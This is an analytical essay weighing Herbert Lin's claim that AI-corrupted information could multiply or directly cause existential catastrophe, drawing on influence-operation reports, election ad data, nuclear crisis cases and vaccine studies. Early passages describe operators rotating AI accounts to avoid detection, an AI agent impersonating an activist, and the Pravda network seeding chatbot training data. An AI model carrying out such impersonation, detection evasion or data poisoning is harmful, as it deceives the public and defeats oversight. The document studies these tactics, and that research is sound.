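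Some pieces of a swarm already exist. One man in rural Bangladesh ran a program that wrote fake stories in fixed batches, and he rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection. In the Iranian exiles' campaign, operators gave a shared AI agent a long-term memory, had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, and used it to talk with his contacts under his name. But a human committee still approved that campaign's output, and Anthropic described no network of agents that coordinated and adapted on its own.

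Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) supports the same modest assessment. In May, Google reported that propagandists' attempts to use its AI had not given them any "breakthrough capabilities". But it also found a pro-Russian campaign that had apparently cloned real journalists' voices and added the fake audio to genuine video.

These reports probably miss a good deal. A company sees only what people do with its own models, and Anthropic cannot see what happens to an operation once its content goes out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted in February that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI also found that China's strategy favors Chinese models running on local machines, which American companies cannot monitor. The operations' low reach may also partly reflect early detection. The companies have a stake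 in what they report as well. OpenAI's June report, for example, concerned Chinese attacks on OpenAI itself and on the data centers its industry needs.

Lin's emphasis on hostile states fits four of Anthropic's nine cases, which served the Russian, Iranian or Emirati governments. The others involved domestic political operators, the exiled opposition group, and firms that sold influence to clients. LKM changed the politics of its sites to suit whoever was paying.

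### Seeding chatbots and forging experts

Some propaganda now seems to be aimed at machines. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues took this as a sign that its operators want the articles to end up in the training data for language models, so that chatbots later repeat Russian claims. They called the tactic "LLM grooming". The design of the sites is good evidence of an attempt, but it does not show how often chatbots repeat the claims. If the tactic works, it would reach people who have never seen a Russian post and who believe they are consulting a neutral source.

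During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, an Iranian state-aligned network used Claude to write messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson, according to Anthropic. The network also attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including the Brookings Institution and RAND. Forgers use these names because some readers still trust them, whereas in the dystopia Lin described the names would add no credibility.

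### The 2026 midterm elections

The largest documented political use of AI in 2026 was overt advertising. Political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, mainly because the 2024 total was only roughly $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the ads.

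The figure measures the use of AI, and many of the ads may have deceived nobody. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. That count found 220 ads made "at least in part" with AI, with $137 million spent on them. The definition covers a harmless background image as well as a fabricated speech.

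Viewers often had no way of knowing whether a campaign video was made with AI. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blamed the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

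The makers were mostly American campaigns and their allies, not the foreign adversaries Lin was concerned about. These domestic groups could pay to reach an audience. That year, Chinese operators posing as ordinary Americans tried to stir up anger over data centers and electricity bills, but OpenAI found no evidence that their posts had spread beyond their own accounts. A deceptive domestic ad could still fit Lin's definition of information warfare, but defenses against foreign states would not stop it.

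### Whether AI has changed public opinion

Before the 2024 elections, the European Commission's vice president Věra Jourová compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences. Some of the incidents people feared did occur, including in New Hampshire, where up to 20,000 voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

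Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the large effects people had predicted for 2024 "did not happen" and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of their argument from the Reuters Institute, points to the inherent difficulty of persuading large numbers of people. Even if a message is easier to produce, it still has to reach someone who is paying attention and has not already decided. According to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*, the Harvard researchers Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders likewise found that a "death of truth" had not materialized in 2024, and they thought AI had mattered more as a tool for mass communication.

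The evidence from 2026 weakens one part of this case, the assumption that AI is a poor persuader once it has someone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI can affect behavior. It raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The part about reach has held up better, because the influence operations that companies uncovered still struggled to find an audience.

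General-purpose chatbots may get around that difficulty, because hundreds of millions of people choose to talk with them every week, sometimes about politics. Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions now use them to find election information. Whoever trains and instructs the popular chatbots would then have the most power to persuade, and a foreign government would have to work indirectly, as the Pravda network seems to be doing.

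Simon and Altay wrote mainly about election outcomes, whereas Lin worried most about trust. Even if an AI campaign changed no votes, it could make people doubt that the strangers they meet online are real. Schroeder and colleagues suggested that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads this doubt, and that people could dismiss genuine critics as bots. The company reports do not help to settle whether campaigns have this effect, because they cover views and followers but not what people came to believe.

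### AI as a corrective

The same ability can work against false beliefs. In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that evidence can sway such believers. Lin noted in 2018 that some techniques for overcoming bias required long one-on-one conversations. No government could afford enough trained people to hold them, but a chatbot can hold millions at little cost.

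It would also come close to Justice Brandeis's remedy of more speech. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where a model had to answer a person's objections, fabricating claims gave it no advantage. One training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

Other researchers, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, have used AI to talk people into conspiracy beliefs, so AI does not inherently lead people toward the truth. Using AI to correct a false belief also depends on people choosing to talk to it. Those most attached to the belief have the least reason to start that conversation, though a chatbot they already use for other things may happen to challenge it.

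## Whether corrupted information can lead to existential catastrophe

Lin's two conclusions describe two routes to catastrophe. Nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change does the damage on the multiplier route, while the loss of public reason is itself the catastrophe on the direct route. Real crises and experiments provide some evidence about the first route, but no society has yet lived through the information dystopia that the second describes.

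### How a nuclear crisis could escalate

Lin developed the nuclear argument in *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), a book he coedited. Its opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020), replays the Cuban missile crisis with social media. In 1962 President Kennedy deliberated in private for days before telling the public about the Soviet missiles. In the replay, independent investigators spot the missiles in commercial satellite images and publish them before Kennedy has seen any evidence. Foreign operatives spread doubts about the facts within NATO countries. News that a U-2 spy plane has gone down over Cuba breaks within the hour, and disgruntled Pentagon officials leak the invasion plan that Kennedy has rejected. Under that pressure, he might not have been free to choose which of Premier Khrushchev's letters to answer, a choice that helped end the crisis.

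Most of the damaging information in this story is true. The missiles, the lost plane and the invasion plan were all real, and only the foreign operatives need to lie. Kennedy loses his days of deliberation because of speed and publicity, and better fact-checking would not restore them. The example still fits Lin's broad idea of a corrupted information ecosystem. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026), he counted provocative content, distractions and "true-but-misleading information" as corruption, along with falsehood.

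Public pressure can also keep a leader from withdrawing a threat, because doing so would look weak. Foreign governments monitor leaders' posts and may mistake a boast meant for voters for a warning. Leaders short of time fall back on System 1 thinking, which handles very large numbers badly. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin (2020) described "psychic numbing": people care a great deal about one life at risk, but 88 lives feel hardly different from 87. They cited a survey about a hypothetical war with Iran in which almost 60 percent of Americans put US troops and war aims first, even if this meant deliberately killing millions of foreign civilians. A frightened public might therefore push a president toward using nuclear weapons.

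Jablanski and her coauthors admitted that the step from individual psychology to mass opinion is "suggestive, but not dispositive". Social media may reveal opinions that people already held.

### A NATO exercise, step by step

Lin's 2026 article focuses on how AI could affect intelligence work. An excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment...* lists deepfakes, fabricated eyewitness accounts and manipulated satellite data. Analysts must treat each plausible fake as potentially real, which uses up their time. Lin describes three hypothetical crises. According to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), these are a crisis over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe triggered by a NATO exercise.

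The European crisis has a precedent in Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on alert, though historians dispute how dangerous the episode was. The following illustration uses the mechanisms Lin described, but the sequence of events is not his.

Suppose NATO moves troops and aircraft for a scheduled exercise. A fabricated video shows an allied general saying that the exercise is cover for an attack on Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic. Forged satellite images show nuclear bombs leaving storage at a base, and fake accounts posing as nearby residents post matching reports. Russian analysts check these claims against their radar, which shows unusual flights because the exercise is real. With hours to decide, Russia's leaders disperse their mobile missiles as a precaution. NATO's satellites detect the dispersal.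 Allied analysts know that their exercise is harmless, so they read the Russian move as preparation for an attack. NATO then raises its alert level, which seems to Moscow to confirm the forged video.

By this point both sides are reacting to real military moves, and exposing the forgery may no longer calm them. But the crisis got this far only because Russian spies, technical sensors, direct calls between commanders and the leaders' own caution all failed to stop it. If, for illustration, each of these four checks had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, all four would fail in about one in 625 such crises. Lin therefore needs to establish that the checks could fail together. He worries that AI-made content could cause this by overloading analysts and, at the same time, leaving less time for calls and reflection.

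False intelligence has already caused one dangerous incident, although no adversary forged it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of the incident, which took place during the 2026 war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format made the error look like ordinary intelligence. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials reexamined the evidence and stopped the operation.

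One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required China to answer the boarding with force, the fighting to spread, and one side to use nuclear weapons on a very large scale. The incident is good evidence that false information can set military forces moving, but much weaker evidence that the later steps would follow.

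Slovic and Lin (2026) made a version of the multiplier claim that does not require a hostile campaign. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published two weeks after CNN's report, they argued that current AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information.

### Two crises between nuclear powers

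On October 23, 2022, Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and told them that Ukraine was preparing to use a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. At the time, Russia was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from Kherson across the Dnipro River. According to Drollette's (2026) *Introduction* to a Bulletin issue on disinformation, the scholar Polina Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other falsehoods to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and so to deter Ukraine and its allies from destroying the retreating force.

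Russia's evidence was poor. Slovenia's government pointed out that one of the published photographs was its own, taken in 2010, and showed smoke detectors. The United States, Britain and France rejected the allegation within a day. Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to three sites, and on November 3 they reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Russia completed its withdrawal eight days later without using a nuclear weapon.

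The Western governments that Shoigu called did not believe his claim, but it alarmed them because a state planning a nuclear strike might begin by inventing a pretext. The danger came from what the lie suggested about Putin's intentions, which outsiders still do not know. Russia did not need social media to deliver the message, since Shoigu could do so by telephone.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to what Lin described. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on May 7, and the two countries exchanged drone and missile attacks until May 10. Several Indian news outlets used a deepfake of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Indian television channels falsely reported that the navy had attacked the port of Karachi, and some falsely announced a coup in Pakistan. Social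 media accounts supporting Pakistan passed off video game footage as combat. Days after the truce, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the country's air force in the Senate by quoting a British newspaper's front page that turned out to be fake.

The most dangerous rumor was that India had hit a nuclear weapons site at Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied striking the site, and the IAEA said no Pakistani nuclear facility had released radiation. Pakistan's commanders, whose reaction mattered most, were also well placed to know the truth.

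Real events, including Indian strikes on Pakistani air bases, were the main causes of escalation. American officials pressed both governments to stop, and the two countries' directors of military operations agreed to a truce by telephone. India disputes that the Americans brokered it. The false reports of victory probably made restraint less popular. After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the truce, Indian social media users abused him and his family, and he locked his account. But the truce held, so public anger did not override the leaders' reasons to stop.

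### Why false stories often stay at home

In both crises, falsehoods did little to persuade the other side. Freedman and Williams had found much the same in an Adelphi book that examined information campaigns in four earlier cases: the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, the US–Iran crisis of 2020, China's messages about COVID-19, and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. They concluded that, with some exceptions, "narratives do not travel well". Foreign audiences distrust unfamiliar sources, and a campaign usually has to exploit existing divisions. Military options, economic risks and political stakes had more influence on the course of each crisis.

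This is a serious objection to the idea that an adversary can talk a foreign public into a nuclear war, but a weaker one to the other mechanisms. Forged satellite data only has to mislead a few analysts, and a campaign at home can make it harder for a government to back down, a danger Freedman and Williams themselves recognized. They also described how advisers dissuaded President Trump from tweeting that he was ordering military families out of South Korea, which North Korea could have taken as a sign of imminent attack. The tweet would have been genuine, and it would have been dangerous because it came from a president.

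Their cases all predate the recent improvement in AI-made text, voices and video, and all ended without nuclear war, as every crisis since 1945 has. That record shows that the checks usually work, but it is too short to rule out a small yearly risk of failure.

### Pandemics and climate change

Corrupted information can also worsen a danger by weakening the response to it. Researchers have measured this most directly for COVID-19 vaccines. For *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA*, Loomba and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 4,000 people in Britain and 4,000 in the United States in September 2020. Most were shown misinformation about the vaccines, and the rest were shown factual information. Before seeing this material, 54.1 percent of the British respondents and 42.5 percent of the Americans said they would definitely accept a vaccine.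 Compared with factual information, the misinformation lowered that share by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

A six-point loss could matter to a country trying to stop a disease from spreading. But the survey measured intentions right after exposure, before any vaccine was available, and everyone in the test group had to see the false material. Roughly four in five Americans eventually received at least one dose, far more than had said they definitely would.

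The effect outside an experiment also depends on how many people see such content. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated this effect in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They tested 130 headlines on more than 18,000 people, used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 popular links about vaccines, and weighted each link by its views in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views, only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that flagged misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while unflagged stories that encouraged doubt lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

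Many of the unflagged stories came from mainstream media. One *Chicago Tribune* headline reported, accurately, that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that officials were investigating. More than 50 million people saw it on Facebook, about six times the views of all the flagged links combined. The study supports Lin's claim that a bad information ecosystem can weaken a society's response to danger. But the newspaper had no hostile purpose, so the story falls outside his definition of information warfare.

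False beliefs may do more damage when the people who hold them run institutions. Drollette quoted the psychologist Lisa Fazio, who wrote that conspiracy theorists now run the US Department of Health and Human Services and spend their days spreading health misinformation. If she is right, the harm no longer depends on how many people see a post, because officials can change what the government recommends. This would fit Lin's fear of institutional decay, although the cause was domestic politics.

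Van der Linden and colleagues (2017) tested a much narrower version of the climate claim in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. Americans who were told that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 points. A misleading petition that claimed to show thousands of dissenting scientists lowered estimates by about 9 points. When people saw both messages, the two effects almost canceled out, but warning people about misinformation in advance preserved up to two-thirds of the gain.

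That experiment shows that misinformation can cancel the effect of accurate information on what people believe, at least briefly. It cannot show how much carbon dioxide disinformation has added to the atmosphere. To estimate that, researchers would have to trace the effect of disinformation through elections and laws, and separate it from the effects of energy costs and lobbying by fossil fuel companies. Organized climate denial is also decades older than social media, and much of it came from domestic industries and their allies. Disinformation has very probably delayed some climate policies, but nobody has shown how much warming that delay caused.

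### How much a multiplier could add

Even a nuclear war or severe warming might not be an existential catastrophe in the strict sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) limits the term existential risk to threats of premature extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A war could kill hundreds of millions of people without meeting either definition if the survivors were able to rebuild.

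Ord estimated that nuclear war and climate change each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If corrupted information doubled both risks, it would add about 1 in 500. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, so a 10 percent increase in that risk would add about 1 in 300. By these figures, the multiplier argument matters most for pandemics, although Lin's 2019 abstract named nuclear war and climate change. Ord's numbers are personal judgments, and nobody has measured how much corrupted information multiplies these risks. The vaccine studies may also be a poor guide to a far deadlier disease, since visible danger could make people more willing to accept protection.

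### Whether an information dystopia could be permanent

Corrupted information could lead directly to existential catastrophe without anyone dying. Ord included an "unrecoverable dystopia" among existential catastrophes, and Bostrom included permanent stagnation. A world that had lost the ability to reason together could therefore qualify, but only if it never recovered and no part of humanity could start again.

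Lin's argument does not explain why the loss of reliable knowledge would be permanent. Societies have recovered before from governments that suppressed knowledge and promoted falsehoods. China closed its universities during the Cultural Revolution and restored competitive entrance exams in 1977. Germany rebuilt a free press after Nazism. Both recoveries drew on knowledge and institutions that had survived elsewhere, so a worldwide collapse would be harder to reverse. But states would still need accurate information to grow food, treat disease and build weapons, and losing it would put them behind their rivals. Governments would therefore have a reason to preserve some reliable knowledge, even if they denied it to their citizens.

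Attackers sometimes come to believe their own falsehoods. Jablanski and her coauthors reported research by Jeffrey Lewis on Russia's false story that the United States could convert its missile defenses in Poland and Romania to hold nuclear missiles and kill Russia's leaders. Russian arms control negotiators came to believe the story and cited it as evidence of American treaty violations. This suggests how falsehood could spread from open societies to closed ones, as it must for Lin's dystopia to be global. But a false belief held by one delegation is far less severe than the end of reasoning in every country.

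A permanent dystopia would be easier to explain if one government, or a few allied ones, controlled the whole world and used surveillance to prevent any challenge. Information warfare could contribute by weakening democracies until such a government took over. But this dystopia would come from too much control over information, whereas Lin describes noise, haste and division. It would also require one power to conquer or absorb its rivals and then stay in power indefinitely, and Lin does not try to show how that could happen.

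### Gradual collapse or recovery

Lin's best defense is that existential catastrophes can happen gradually. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguished decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms build up and reinforce each other, weakening society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Her example combines manipulation and lost trust with insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* similarly compares AI's effects, including the loss of a "shared sense of reality", to the slow, complex cascades of a nuclear winter.

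Kasirzadeh offers a reply to the objection that Lin is wrong because no single campaign could end civilization. Her account also explains why studies of one election might miss the danger. But in her account, manipulation does its damage together with other harms, and a further shock completes the collapse. Corrupted information then contributes to an existential catastrophe but does not cause one alone, so her argument supports Lin's multiplier claim more than his direct one. Someone would still have to show that the harms reinforce each other faster than societies repair them, and that a collapse would be permanent. A gradual decline would also give people more time to respond than a sudden disaster.

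Eric Rosenbach and Katherine Mansted, in *Can Democracy Survive in the Information Age?* (2018), were more hopeful that people would respond. They agreed with Lin that democracy depends on reliable information and that Russia had used modern technology against democracy. But they considered democracies resilient and wanted governments to defend the information ecosystem with a national strategy. Free elections, courts and a critical press help a democracy find and correct its mistakes, although a successful information warfare campaign could weaken those institutions.

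The aftermath of the 2020 US presidential election gives some support to both views. Courts rejected the claims of widespread fraud, and Congress certified the result within hours of the attack on the Capitol. Years later, polls still found that most Republicans did not believe Joe Biden had won legitimately.
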